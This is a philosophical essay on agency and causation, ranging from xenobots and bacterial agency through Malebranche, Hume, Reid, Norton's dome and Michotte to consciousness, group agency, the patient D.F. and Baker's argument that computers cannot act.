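Nicholson's argument never centred on predictability or human design. A printer that makes its own parts still needs someone to supply and maintain it. The proposed new definition of a machine is also very broad. It covers anything, whether designed by people or evolved, that extends an agent's power to change the world, including domestic animals. Cows are machines in this sense, but they still eat for their own sake, so such machines can have intrinsic purposes.

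Xenobots are a harder case. In 2020 Sam Kriegman, Bongard, Levin and others gave an evolutionary algorithm two simulated building blocks, skin cells and heart muscle cells from the frog *Xenopus laevis*. The algorithm searched for the shapes and arrangements of cells that would move fastest in a virtual environment. The team then built the best designs from frog embryo cells by microsurgery. The xenobots crawled, although they had no nerves and their genome was unaltered. Their shape and the placement of the muscle determined how they moved.

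A xenobot fits both sides of Nicholson's contrast between organisms and machines. Its makers assembled it from existing parts for their own purpose, but those parts are alive, and xenobots can close their own wounds. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that everything must be one or the other, though it does not refute the closure view, on which we should ask how the xenobot's activity bears on its survival. The first xenobots lived for some days on yolk stored in their cells. Their cells maintained themselves, but crawling brought them no food and served only the experimenters. A xenobot designed to survive by crawling toward food would, by Nicholson's own standard, crawl on its own behalf. Building one would still not show how to create living organisation, because that organisation would have come from the frog.

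In his 2025 essay *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, Levin largely agrees that the machines built so far are nothing like life, but he expects such claims to go out of date quickly. He would also like to replace the question of whether something is a machine. When we call something a machine or an agent, he thinks, we are proposing a way to deal with it. We rewire a clock, reset a thermostat, train a dog and reason with a person, and we can find out which method works only by experiment. A surgeon may reasonably treat a patient's body as a mechanism even though a psychotherapist treats the same patient as a person.

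This is sensible advice for laboratory work. But a method's success needs explaining, and we can train a dog with food partly because dogs need to eat. Levin could accept this as another hypothesis to test. If so, he has not replaced the question of what makes something an agent, though he has given us a reason to investigate before answering it.

### Whether agency explains anything

Some biologists object that attributing agency to an organism explains nothing, even when the attribution is true. In 2025 James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne called biological agency "a concept without a research program". According to Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (July 2026), they think the concept is either a new name for something familiar or an appeal to a vague power of the whole organism. If agency is the capacity to act in ways that promote one's goals, then it is circular to say that a hare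 dodged a fox because of its agency. DiFrisco regards talk of an organism's decisions as convenient shorthand for a mechanism that operates at several scales. The philosopher Samir Okasha similarly suspects that "agency" is often a fancy word for plasticity, the ability to respond to the same stimulus in different ways.

Sonia Sultan, one of the biologists they criticise, replies that they have misread her. In 2022 she, Armin Moczek and Denis Walsh defined agency as a living system's capacity to take part in its own persistence by regulating itself in response to conditions. She says this capacity involves no conscious desire and nothing beyond physical processes, and that biologists can test how widespread it is.

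Even within this camp, some of the larger claims look doubtful. In *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, Potter (2025) defends agent causation at length, but finds that the evidence does not support the claim, taken literally, that developing organisms actively and purposively control their own development.

DiFrisco and Gawne are right that agency does not explain why the hare went left. Metabolism does not explain why one particular reaction occurred either, but biologists still need the word because it names a kind of organisation they can study. Closure could be useful in the same way, because it specifies which parts depend on which, and an experimenter can test this by blocking the production of one part and seeing what else fails. Such an experiment would show how an organism maintains itself, but it is less clear whether it would also tell us anything about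 action.

### Staying alive and acting

While the woman who voted at the meeting sleeps that night, her heart beats and her skin sweats. Her own organisation controls both, and both help to keep her alive, but she does neither in the sense that she raised her arm. Self-maintenance therefore does not seem sufficient for action. Barandiaran and his co-authors also require that she regulate her dealings with her surroundings, but this does not help much, because sweating does that too. Their account leaves open the possibility that the bacterium's swimming is more like her sweating than like her vote.

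A defender could say that a bacterium has no nervous system and that swimming is the closest it can come to an action like voting. In an animal with a brain, the actions would be the movements that the brain coordinates for the animal as a whole. This is plausible, but it distinguishes voting from sweating by how the brain guides the movement, as Frankfurt and the causal theorists do. We could then use closure to decide which things can be agents, but we would need another theory to decide which of their movements are actions.

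Self-maintenance may not be necessary for action either. A hunger striker acts against her own survival, and a honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal. Biologists can explain the bee by treating the colony as the thing that maintains itself, but this makes the sting look more like the colony's action than the bee's. The hunger striker may have no comparable group to preserve. We also seem able to imagine agents that have nothing to maintain, such as God, whom Reid thought the most powerful agent of all.

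The usual answer is that an agent must belong to a self-maintaining system, although not everything it does has to help maintain that system. The hunger striker can starve herself only because her body has kept her alive until now. But this does not explain the source of her standards, by which eating would be a failure. Barandiaran and Moreno have suggested that nervous systems have a second kind of self-maintenance, in which patterns of brain activity and behaviour sustain one another. These patterns form an identity that a person may protect even when doing so harms her body. If that is enough for agency, a machine without a metabolism might be an agent. Engineers could give a robot habits that last only as long as it keeps acting on them, and it would then have something of its own to lose even though it was not alive.

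## The view that physical causation is equally puzzling

When a white billiard ball hits a red one, we see only the white ball arriving and the red ball rolling away. We can predict where the red ball will go, but it is hard to say what about the white ball makes the red one move. Elisabeth thought she understood how one body pushes another and was puzzled only by the soul. If nobody can explain why the red ball moves, then physical causation is a mystery too.

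Philosophers have drawn different conclusions from this parallel. Some conclude that agency poses no special problem, because a decision that moves an arm is no more puzzling than any other cause. Others conclude that causation is part of the unsolved problem, and that we cannot expect to understand how minds fit into the physical world while we take the physical world for granted. The boldest conclusion is that our idea of a cause comes from our own experience of acting, so we understand how one object pushes another only by analogy with what people do.

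### Malebranche's colliding balls

Nicolas Malebranche, a French priest and follower of Descartes, denied in *The Search for Truth* (1674–75) that anyone's will could move even "the smallest body in the world". He held that a true cause has a necessary connection with its effect, and that the mind can perceive this connection. He therefore thought that one event does not truly cause another if we can conceive of the first happening without the second. We can easily conceive of someone willing their arm to rise while the arm stays still, so on this view the will does not truly cause the arm to move.

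We can just as easily conceive of a ball that strikes another and leaves it at rest. In a passage quoted on a Pomona College course page, Malebranche wrote that a ball that strikes another "communicates to it nothing of its own", because it does not have the force it seems to pass on. Only the will of an omnipotent being passes his test, because it would be a contradiction for such a being to will something that did not happen. He concluded that God is the only true cause. The collision is only an "occasional" cause, the occasion on which God moves the second ball according to general laws. Malebranche applied this doctrine to all of nature, although historians used to treat it as a desperate repair to Descartes's account of mind and body.

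He also argued that nobody can do what they do not know how to do. To raise an arm, a person would have to send spirits through the right nerves into the right muscles, and most people do not know which ones these are. Anatomists know more, but they are no better at raising their arms. By this standard a billiard ball cannot move anything either, because it knows nothing.

Malebranche's test is probably too strict. Gasser, in *Agent-causation and Its Place in Nature*, argues that causes do not have to make their effects necessary, because something can always interfere before the effect occurs. A lit match can cause a fire even though a gust of wind might have blown it out. If so, the fact that we can imagine the second ball staying still does not show that the first ball is powerless.

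Malebranche's doctrine also shows that the parallel with physical causation may not rescue agency. He puts the woman who votes on a par with a billiard ball only by denying that either of them moves anything.

### Gravity without contact

Isaac Newton's *Principia* (1687) cast doubt on Elisabeth's assumption that bodies move one another only by contact. According to Newton's law, any two bodies attract each other with a force proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. The sun therefore holds the earth in orbit from millions of miles away, apparently without touching it.

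Chomsky (2009), in *The Mysteries of Nature*, describes how leading scientists of the time objected to Newton's principle of attraction. Christiaan Huygens called it an absurdity, and Leibniz accused Newton of bringing back the hidden sympathies that the new science had ridiculed. Newton largely agreed with them. In a letter of 1693 he wrote that no competent thinker could believe that one body acts on another through a vacuum without anything to transmit the action. He looked for a mechanism, failed to find one, and said that he framed no hypotheses. It was enough for him that gravity existed and followed the laws he had stated. He still speculated that a "most subtle spirit" hidden in bodies might explain both their attraction and how animals' limbs move at the command of the will.

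Descartes had offered Elisabeth an old theory of weight as a model for the soul, though his own view was that particles push heavy things down. After Newton, the old theory looked rather less false than Descartes's own. John Locke found gravity inconceivable but accepted that Newton had proved it, and he thought that God could have given matter the power of thought in the same way. Charles Darwin later asked in a notebook why thought, "a secretion of the brain", should be more wonderful than gravity, "a property of matter".

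The SelfAwarePatterns blog post *The mechanical philosophy and mysterianism* (2020) objects that gravity was only temporarily puzzling. In Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity, matter and energy warp the spacetime around them, and the effects spread at the speed of light. The post concludes that Einstein vindicated the mechanical philosophy, because the sun does not act across empty space.

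Einstein removed the action at a distance that Newton found most absurd, but the mechanical philosophers wanted more than an unbroken path from cause to effect. Galileo thought that we understand something only when a craftsman could build a model of it, and no craftsman could model spacetime with levers and wheels. General relativity also doesn't explain why matter should warp spacetime. The parallel between minds and bodies doesn't depend on distance anyway, since the balls in Malebranche's example were touching.

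### Whether "body" still means anything

Chomsky thinks that Newton's discovery left the mind-body problem without a clear notion of body. Gilbert Ryle mocked Descartes's soul as the ghost in the machine, and Chomsky (2014) replies in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* that "Newton exorcised the machine, leaving the ghost intact." In lectures that Feser (2010) quotes, Chomsky says that we can pose the problem sensibly only if we have "a definite conception of body". Descartes had one. He held that bodies take up space and move one another by contact, so he could ask whether speech or choice was beyond what such things can do. Newton showed that even stones and planets do not behave like this, and nobody had another definite conception to replace Descartes's.

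On this view, the word "physical" covers whatever scientists more or less understand at the moment, and its meaning will change when they understand more. Chomsky's favourite precedent is chemistry. In 1927 Bertrand Russell observed that nobody could reduce the laws of chemistry to those of physics. Physicists united the two soon afterwards, but only because quantum theory had transformed physics, while chemistry stayed almost the same. Someone who had declared chemical bonds unreal because they did not fit the physics of 1900 would have been wrong. Chomsky suspects that neuroscience may likewise have to change before it can accommodate the mind.

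Chomsky does not think this makes agency any less mysterious. He says scientists have learned a good deal about how a person reaches for a cup, but do not even ask why she carries out that plan and not another. Chalmers counted the deliberate control of behaviour among the easy problems, but Chomsky thinks choice "remains as mysterious to us as it was to seventeenth century scientists".

It is an exaggeration to say that we cannot state the problem. Barbara Montero and other philosophers have suggested defining the physical negatively, as whatever is not fundamentally mental. If none of the ultimate constituents of an arm, whatever they turn out to be, wants anything or does anything on purpose, we can still ask how a creature made entirely of such constituents raises its arm. In this form, Elisabeth's question does not depend on any theory of contact, and it would remain after another revolution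 in physics unless physicists or philosophers found that the constituents have minds.

Chomsky's history does support the more modest claim that we cannot rule out a power to act just because we cannot conceive how matter could have it. Newton's critics would have ruled out gravity for the same reason. But Newton made up for gravity's being inconceivable by giving a precise law from which he could calculate the tides and the orbits of the planets. No one who believes in a basic power to act has offered a comparable law.

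### Hume and Reid on power

In "Of the Idea of Necessary Connexion", section VII of his *Enquiry* (1748), David Hume asks where we get the idea of power. He starts from the principle that every simple idea copies something we have felt or perceived. When one billiard ball hits another, we see one motion and then the other, but no power that connects them. If we could see that power, we could predict the outcome of the first collision we watched, instead of having to learn it from experience.

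Hume gave three reasons for doubting that we perceive causal power in ourselves when we decide to move our limbs and they move. If we perceived the power of the will, we would understand the union of soul and body, which is as mysterious as anything in nature. We would also understand why the will can move the tongue and fingers but not the heart or liver. A man whose arm has suddenly become paralysed often tries to move it at first, and feels exactly as he did when he could. Finally, the will moves the arm only through muscles, nerves and perhaps something smaller still, none of which the person feels.

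In a footnote Hume also considered the effort we feel when something resists us. He admitted that this feeling is part of the everyday idea of power, but denied that it could be the source of the idea. He argued that we think of God as powerful without supposing that God meets resistance, and that we cannot know from the feeling of effort alone what will follow.

Hume concluded that our idea of causal power comes from habit. After we have seen many collisions, the sight of one ball approaching another leads us to expect the second to move, and we mistake this expectation for a power in the balls. He defined a cause as an object followed by another, where all objects similar to the first are followed by objects similar to the second. He rejected Malebranche's solution, which he compared to a journey into fairyland. If our ignorance of how bodies act is a reason to deny them power, he argued,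 we should also deny it to God, because we know just as little about how a divine mind acts.

The best support for the view that agency is no more puzzling than any other cause is Hume's argument. *Interactionism and Physicality*, which cites a 1990 paper by Tim Crane and D. H. Mellor, makes the point in Hume's terms. If causation is regular succession, then decisions can cause movements, because arms regularly rise when people decide to raise them. This answers Elisabeth's objection about contact, but not Kim's worry that nerves and muscles already fully cause the movement, because regularities do not give the decision anything further to contribute.

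Thomas Reid accepted that we find no power in billiard balls but drew the opposite conclusion. He held that only a being with will and understanding can have active power, so a person who raises an arm is a clear case of a cause, and we call a billiard ball a cause only in a loose sense. He thought that physicists who look for causes are actually looking for laws, and a law cannot do anything. In his words, "the rules of navigation never navigated a ship." Reid argued that something must act in accordance with the law of gravity, and since matter cannot act, it must be God or some agent that God employs. He therefore thought that Newton, in discovering the law, had done everything a physicist could do.

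People are not such a clear case of causation either. Reid admitted that he could not tell whether an act of will affects the nerves or is only the occasion on which something else moves them. He was sure only that people cause their own decisions, a power that starts and finishes within the mind. So even Reid had no answer to Elisabeth's question about how the mind moves the body.

### Physics without causes

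By the twentieth century some philosophers were prepared to abandon the idea of causes. Russell (1912), in *Notion of Cause*, wrote that physicists had stopped looking for causes because "there are no such things". He looked up the word in a philosophical dictionary and found three definitions that contradicted one another. He also thought the principle "same cause, same effect" failed on close inspection. If any time passes between the cause and the effect, something might intervene. We can rule this out by including all the surroundings in the cause, but then the cause is so detailed that it will never happen twice. He pointed out that astronomy has only a formula relating the positions and motions of the bodies at different times. An astronomer can use it to calculate last year's eclipse from today's positions as easily as next year's.

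Norton (2003), in *Causation as Folk Science*, poses a dilemma about the claim that cause and effect govern nature. If the claim limits what a scientific theory can contain, the history of science counts against it. Philosophers once required causes to have goals, then to act only where they are, then to determine their effects, and later theories overturned each requirement. If the claim sets no limits, any science will satisfy it, and calling a process causal adds nothing to our description of it.

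Norton also has an example, in which a ball of unit mass sits at the top of a frictionless dome. The dome has a special shape. At a distance *r* from the top, measured along the surface, it has dropped by (2/3*g*)*r*^(3/2), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The outward force on the ball is then √*r*, so Newton's second law gives:

d²*r*/d*t*² = √*r*

In one solution, the ball stays at the top forever, with *r* = 0. In others, it sits still until any time *T* and then slides off in any direction, with *r* = (*t* − *T*)⁴/144. Differentiating this twice gives (*t* − *T*)²/12, which is √*r*, as the law requires. Nothing pushes the ball at *T*, and Newton's laws do not even give a probability that it will move in the next minute.

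To show how this seemingly impossible motion could happen, Norton suggests running it backwards. If someone slides the ball up the dome at exactly the right speed, it will come to rest at the top. Newton's laws allow the same motion in reverse, so a ball can also rest at the top and then slide down. This argument does not work for a hemisphere, because the ball would take forever to reach the top.

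Critics think the dome is not a fair example. Its curvature is infinite at the top, and on a smoother surface the ball's starting position and speed would determine its entire motion. *Causal fundamentalism in physics* (2009) argues that the example violates the causal core of Newtonian mechanics. No real dome could have this shape, because it would be made of atoms. But Norton is asking what Newton's theory allows, and if we exclude the dome because the ball's motion has no cause, we assume the principle he doubts.

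The ball, like a decaying atom, has no determining cause, but it does not act. Something other than the lack of a determining cause must therefore distinguish Chisholm's prime movers from it.

Norton thinks we can keep talking about causes. He thinks they are real to the same degree as caloric, the fluid that physicists once thought heat was. Heat is not a fluid, but it still flows along a metal bar as one would, so long as none of it turns into other forms of energy. PhilPapers' *Causal eliminativism* describes the similar view of the "neo-Russellians", who hold that causation exists, but only at higher levels than fundamental physics. Russell himself came to accept causal terms in science.

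On this view, a decision could be a cause in the same sense as a collision. This would suit Davidson, who needs only ordinary causation, but not Reid or O'Connor, who believe in a power that is more than a useful approximation.

### Causes as things we could use

Science needs some idea of cause, as Nancy Cartwright argued in a 1979 paper. An insurance company for teachers had written to tell her that its policyholders lived longer than other people. She could believe this without supposing that buying a policy would lengthen her life. We need the idea of a cause, as well as the statistics, to distinguish a good way of living longer from a useless one.

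Peter Menzies and Huw Price built a theory of causation on this connection in *Causation as a Secondary Quality* (1993). On their view, an event A causes a distinct event B if and only if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. A barometer falls before a storm, but nobody can start a storm by pushing the needle down, so the falling barometer does not cause the storm. Heating water causes it to boil, because an agent can make water boil by heating it.

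The obvious objection is that the definition is circular, because bringing something about is causing it. Menzies and Price answer with a comparison to colour. We might say that a thing is red if it looks red to normal people in good light. This would be circular if people had to understand "red" before they could know what looking red was like, but a child can learn that by seeing red things. Similarly, they argue, we have all directly experienced doing one thing and thereby achieving another since early childhood, and we do not need the general idea of causation to recognise that experience.

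The reply works as an account of how we learn the word, but it is less convincing as an account of what causation is, because some causes are beyond anyone's control. Menzies and Price discuss the 1989 San Francisco earthquake, which was due to movements of the earth's plates. They suggest that we can call these movements a cause because they resemble, in the important respects, smaller things that people can control. But the important respects are presumably the ones that matter causally, which makes the account circular again.

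Others complain that the theory makes causation depend on us, so that nothing could have caused anything before there were agents. The comparison with colour helps here. Rubies were red before anybody saw them, because they would have looked red to someone who did. Price, answering James Woodward's criticisms, maintains that the theory's subjectivity "survives unscathed" once we describe it properly. Woodward's own theory explains causes by interventions, which are changes made from outside a system and need not involve people. But he defines interventions in causal terms. Gijsbers and de Bruin (2014), in *How agency can solve interventionism's problem of circularity*, point out that this makes it mysterious how anyone could begin to learn about causes, and propose starting with a more primitive notion of agency and working up to Woodward's.

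If Menzies and Price are right about what causation is, Davidson's theory of action is in difficulty. Davidson explains acting as a kind of causing, and they explain causing by what agents can do, so at most one of these explanations can be basic. There is no conflict if agency comes first only in the sense that we learn about it before we learn about causation. Children likewise learn about water before they learn about hydrogen, even though water is made of hydrogen and oxygen.

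### Feeling causes and seeing them

Hedda Hassel Mørch, in *The Argument for Panpsychism from Experience of Causation*, defends a stronger version of Reid's idea. She thinks that we do experience causal power, but only in our own willing and motivation. Mørch argues that when someone in severe pain has no reason to put up with it, her trying to escape it is not just a regularity. Once we know how pain feels, we can see why it makes her try. Hume's paralysed man is no objection, because the connection is between the feeling and the trying, and he does try. Mørch concludes that if physical things have powers, we can conceive of these powers only as something like will or feeling. This leads her towards panpsychism, the view that some form of experience exists throughout nature.

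One difficulty for Mørch is pain asymbolia, a rare condition in which people with brain damage say they feel pain but do not mind it or pull away. She could reply that their pain has lost the unpleasantness that gives it its power. It is also unclear why our inability to conceive of other kinds of power should be evidence of what electrons are like. It may only reflect the limits of our imagination. Many of Newton's contemporaries found attraction at a distance inconceivable, but physicists came to accept it.

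Gasser agrees with Mørch that we experience causation but thinks that we feel the powers of other things as well as our own. When you walk into a door while thinking about something else, you feel its hardness. When you lift a dumbbell, you feel it pull on your arms. He points out that our sense of proprioception tracks the position of our limbs and lets us adjust our effort to the load. The door is the better example because a person lost in thought isn't trying to do anything to it. Hume would answer that she feels a pressure and then a pain, and that her belief in the door's power comes from past experience.

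The Belgian psychologist Albert Michotte found evidence that people can get an impression of causation just by watching. In experiments published in 1946, he showed people a small shape that moved across a screen until it reached a second shape. The first shape stopped and the second immediately moved off. People said that the first had launched the second, although they knew they were looking at painted lines on a turning disc. If the second shape stayed still for about a fifth of a second before it moved, the impression disappeared and they saw two separate movements. They also had the impression when a wooden ball appeared to launch a spot of light, which they knew was impossible.

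The dependence on timing suggests that the impression comes from the visual system and not from reasoning. This counts against the claim that only acting can give us an idea of one thing making another happen, though it does not show that people see power, since the painted lines had none. A defender of the claim can reply that the viewers had been pushing things all their lives. Alan Leslie and Stephanie Keeble reported in 1987 that six-month-old babies already distinguish launching from similar displays with a delay, but babies that age have handled a lot of objects. David Rakison and Mireille Krogh later found that moving toys with sticky mittens helped babies of four and a half months to notice launching. But Elena Mascalzoni and her colleagues found that newborns, who have hardly moved anything, prefer to look at launching displays. So acting probably improves the ability to notice launching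 rather than creating it.

Even if we had learned about causes entirely from our own actions, it would not follow that only agents are causes. Similarly, people first measured length in feet, but length is not a property of human bodies alone.

### The bacterium and the stone

Most of the views in this debate treat a bacterium swimming toward sugar the same way as a stone falling off a cliff. For Malebranche, God moves both. For Hume, each movement regularly follows certain conditions, and for Norton, neither has a cause at the level of fundamental physics. Mørch's argument implies that the stone's particles have something like a will, as do the bacterium's. Menzies and Price can say how a person might make either one move, but not whether either one moves itself. So although Elisabeth was wrong to think that pushing needs no explanation, a general puzzle about power cannot explain why anyone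 would want to call the bacterium an agent and not the stone.

We can distinguish a stone's motion from a bacterium's without solving the puzzle of physical causation. The stone's path depends on where it started, the pull of the earth and the resistance of the air. The bacterium's path also depends on its own sensing and on machinery that it maintains itself. A follower of Hume can describe this difference in terms of regularities, and a believer in powers can describe the same difference in terms of powers.

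## Whether agency can be separated from consciousness

A bacterium's swimming differs from a stone's fall in how it is controlled, and we can describe that difference without deciding whether the bacterium feels anything. If agency requires only control, Elisabeth's question is separate from the question about experience. But Jonas thought that nothing has purposes of its own without some felt concern for its own existence. If he was right, we could not explain how a physical thing acts without first explaining how it feels, and her question would be part of Chalmers's hard problem. We can test this by looking for beings that feel but cannot act, or act without feeling.

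### The Weather Watchers

Galen Strawson, in *Mental Reality* (1994), imagined the Weather Watchers, a race of intelligent creatures who spend their lives "rooted to the ground, profoundly interested in the local weather" (quoted in Atheist Ethicist, 2018). They have sensations, thoughts, emotions, beliefs and desires, but they lack the physiology for any kind of behaviour. One of them might hope all morning for sun and be delighted when the clouds part, and nobody could tell by looking. If such creatures are possible, a being can feel and want things without being able to do anything about them.

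The usual objection is that wanting already involves a readiness to act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to want something is to be disposed to do whatever you believe is likely to bring it about. Janet may crave a mango but be too tired or busy to go to the shop, though she would go if it were more convenient. The Weather Watchers are not disposed to do anything, so on this theory they have no desires and Strawson has described them wrongly.

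*Whimsical Desires* (Milligan 2007) follows Strawson in rejecting one possible defence of the theory, that the Weather Watchers are disposed to act because they would act if they had limbs. A paralysed person still tries to move, so she still has the disposition, but a Weather Watcher has never had anything to try with. If what it would do after becoming an agent counts as a disposition it has now, we can attribute almost any disposition to almost anything. Milligan, for example, is disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan and Isolde*. A heap of the chemicals in his body would also applaud if someone first assembled them into Milligan, but the heap has no such disposition now.

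Milligan also gives a more ordinary example. Suppose your friend has written a paper about the chemistry of a distant planet. You hope he is right, so for his sake you want the planet to be as he describes. You have no other interest in it, and you know that nothing you could do would make any difference. This looks like a real desire, though it involves no obvious disposition to act.

Strawson thought that desire is tied to pleasure and displeasure instead. In *Wanting and Affect*, Roughley agrees that wanting is not a disposition to act, but he thinks Strawson's own method also counts against a necessary link with feeling. He imagines "Disaffected Weather Watchers", who have lost the capacity for pleasure and displeasure but still set standards for the weather and notice whether it meets them. For Roughley, to want something is to have an attitude one could express by saying, for example,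 "Let it be the case that the sun shines." This requires beliefs, because a creature must have some idea of how things are before it can require them to be otherwise. But it may not require feelings, in which case a thing that feels nothing could still want something.

The Weather Watchers do not quite show that there can be consciousness without agency. They cannot move, but Strawson was concerned only with outward behaviour, and a Weather Watcher might still work out whether it will rain tomorrow. If working something out counts as acting, as Wong suggests, the Weather Watcher is still an agent. To remove all agency, we would have to imagine a creature whose thoughts and sensations just come to it, as they do in some dreams. Such a life would be very limited, but it does not seem impossible. The claim that experience requires agency therefore needs an argument. The theory that wanting involves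 a readiness to act is not enough, because a creature could have sensations without wanting anything.

### Whether a firm can act

The security firm that built the guard robot signs contracts, borrows money and sues its debtors. Few people think the firm feels anything beyond what its staff feel. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some organised groups are agents in their own right. They count a thing as an agent if it has states that represent how the world is, states that motivate it, and the capacity to act on both. Their first example is a small robot on a table that finds cylinders lying on their sides and stands them up.

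List and Pettit use a puzzle about voting to argue that a group's beliefs are not just the beliefs of its members. Suppose the security firm has three directors, who agree that it should open a new depot if and only if demand will rise and the firm can afford the loan.

| | Will demand rise? | Can we afford the loan? | Should we open the depot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
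| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent, but the majority verdicts taken together are not, so the firm cannot have a coherent policy if it adopts the majority view on every question. It could instead have the directors vote only on the two reasons and let the conclusion follow. The firm would then open the depot because it judged that demand would rise and that it could afford the loan, even though only one director believes both and the other two think the depot is a mistake.

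This shows that a firm's judgement can differ from its directors' judgements, but not that the firm would have any judgements without conscious directors. The directors understand what a loan is and why demand matters, and the procedure only combines their answers. We could remove their understanding by replacing each director with a simple device that votes by a fixed rule. The firm would then be an agent only if the robot with the cylinders is one, and whether such a robot can be an agent was the original question. So the firm is either an agent that relies heavily on its directors' understanding or a disputed case like the robot.

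Some philosophers also disagree about whether groups lack experience. List argued in 2018 that groups probably lack it, because they integrate information much less than a brain does. Eric Schwitzgebel argued in 2015 that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. Most readers have taken his argument as a problem for materialism.

### Whether a bacterium can want sugar

Simple organisms are better examples, because no conscious being works inside them. In *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul*, the biologists Eva Jablonka and Simona Ginsburg argue that life existed long before consciousness. They think that a minimally conscious animal must be able, among other things, to perceive whole objects, combine several senses with memory, and shift its attention. Most vertebrates, some arthropods, and the squid, cuttlefish and octopus meet this standard. Bacteria do not, but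 Jablonka and Ginsburg still count them as agents because they flexibly pursue their own goals. A torpedo is not an agent on this view, because its makers and users set its goals.

Meincke (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Living Consciousness*, objects that this position is unstable. She asks in what sense a bacterium pursues its goals, rather than merely serving them, if it is as unfeeling as a torpedo. Following Jonas, she argues that a being that does not feel itself has no needs and therefore no goals, so it is not an agent, or at least not of the kind we know. She concludes that even the simplest organisms have some faint experience.

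Part of this argument depends on what "need" means. To say that a houseplant needs water is to say that it will die without it. The plant's own organisation sets that requirement, so the need belongs to the plant even if it feels nothing. Meincke would answer that this kind of need explains why water is good for the plant but not why an indifferent plant would make any effort to get it. Natural selection offers an explanation, at least for the bacterium. Bacteria that tumbled less often in rising sugar left more descendants, whether or not they cared about getting it.

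Meincke thinks such explanations are incomplete because mechanical explanation cannot capture effort. If they were complete, she thinks, things would simply happen in the bacterium and it would not act. She and her opponents disagree about whether the bacterium's steering is pursuit, and they could still disagree even if they agreed on every fact about how it steers. It is unclear how adding a feeling would make this steering pursuit, unless the feeling changed what the bacterium did. If two bacteria swam identically up the same gradient, one with a faint experience and one without, an experimenter watching them would have no reason to call only one of them an agent.

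### Control without awareness

People are not conscious of everything that guides their movements. In 1988 carbon monoxide poisoning damaged the brain of a 34-year-old woman whom researchers call D.F. Afterwards she could still see colours and textures, but could not recognise objects by their shape or tell whether a line was vertical or horizontal.

Melvyn Goodale, David Milner and their colleagues published a famous test of D.F.'s abilities in 1991. They used an upright disc with a slot about 12.5 cm long, set at 0, 45, 90 or 135 degrees. When they asked her to report the slot's angle, in words or by matching it, her answers had little to do with the real angle. When they asked her to post a card through it, she had no particular difficulty. Video recordings showed that her hand began turning the right way as soon as she reached for the slot, so she was not finding the angle by bumping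 against the edges. To explain this, Goodale and Milner proposed that one visual pathway in the brain guides movement and another, which was badly damaged in D.F., supports conscious perception of shape.

Later researchers doubted that the separation was so clean. In 2012 Marc Himmelbach and his colleagues compared D.F.'s results with those of a larger group of healthy people and found her movements less consistently normal than the first reports had suggested. In the same year Thomas Schenk used a mirror to separate what she saw from what she touched. When she reached for the image of a cylinder and there was nothing there to feel, her grip no longer matched its size, and he suggested that she had been relying on touch. Robert Whitwell, working with Goodale and Milner, replied in 2014 that her grip still matched the width she saw even when the object she felt never changed width. She apparently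 needed to touch something, but she could not have learned from touch how wide to open her hand.

Even on Goodale and Milner's interpretation, D.F.'s case does not show that someone can act without being conscious. She understood the request, knew roughly where the slot was and meant to post the card. She seems to have lacked awareness of the slot's angle, which her hand was using, though she may have experienced it without being able to report it. But if she did lack that awareness, detailed control of a movement does not require awareness of the features that control it.

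This control was also limited to objects in front of D.F., who could not keep an object's shape in mind and use it to guide her hand later. In a 1994 test, she looked at a block, and two seconds after it was taken away she reached as if it were still there. Her grip no longer matched the block's size, although healthy people's grip still did after thirty seconds.

Studies of facilitated communication show another way that people can act without being aware of it. In this practice, a helper supports the hand of someone who cannot speak while that person types. Many helpers sincerely believed that they were only steadying the hand. In 1993 Douglas Wheeler and his colleagues tested twelve people with autism by showing pictures to them and their helpers, neither of whom could see the other's picture. When the pictures were different, the typed answers never named the one that only the disabled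 person had seen, and sometimes named the helper's. The helpers were conscious throughout, but they chose words and found the keys without experiencing themselves as the ones acting.

### The feeling of being the source

The experience of acting can also occur without the action. William James described a patient who had no feeling in one arm. The patient closed his eyes and tried to raise the arm while somebody held it down, and he was astonished to find that it had not moved when he looked. In *Causal Compatibilism about Agentive Phenomenology*, Horgan discusses a more extreme case, a brain in a vat that exactly matches yours. He thinks it would have the same experience of raising an arm as you do, even though it has no arm.

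Horgan's main worry is that this experience might be mistaken even in healthy people. He says that when you raise your arm, you feel that you are the source of the movement and that you could have refrained. The feeling persists even when you hand your wallet to an armed thief, although refusing would be crazy. He contrasts this with a door that swings shut and knocks your arm forward, which feels bound to happen.

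Some bodily movements do feel as if our own mental states caused them. A sudden pain makes you wince, and in the *Pink Panther* films, exasperation with Inspector Clouseau makes his superior's eye twitch. But we do not experience these movements as actions. This is a difficulty for Davidson's view that raising an arm is a movement that one's mental states cause. If acting feels like being the source of a movement and not like being moved by one's states, then either the theory is false or the experience is an illusion. Horgan thinks the same doubt arises if physical events completely cause our movements, or if determinism is true.

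Horgan argues that the experience is probably accurate even if all three claims are true. His reason for doubting that it refutes the causal theory also applies to the other two claims. However closely you attend to raising your arm, you cannot tell whether the experience rules out physical causes. He therefore treats that question as one for theory to settle.

He may be too optimistic about the feeling that we could have refrained, which is the part that determinism most obviously threatens. But even if he is wrong and the experience is always an illusion, the woman at the meeting would still have voted in order to pass the motion. We would have learned that voting is not what it feels like. The facilitators acted without the experience, and James's patient had it without moving his arm, so the experience is unlikely to be what makes a movement an action.

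### Baker's argument

Lynne Rudder Baker (1981), in *Why Computers Can't Act*, argued that agency requires not a feeling but a way of thinking about oneself. Her argument has three premises:

1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
2. Forming intentions requires an irreducible first-person perspective.
3. Machines have no such perspective.

It follows that machines are not agents. Baker took the first premise to be true by definition. She based the second on Hector-Neri Castañeda's view that to intend something is to think, with endorsement, a thought such as "I shall do A." Someone who thinks "J. Johnson shall do A" has not yet formed an intention, even if he is J. Johnson.

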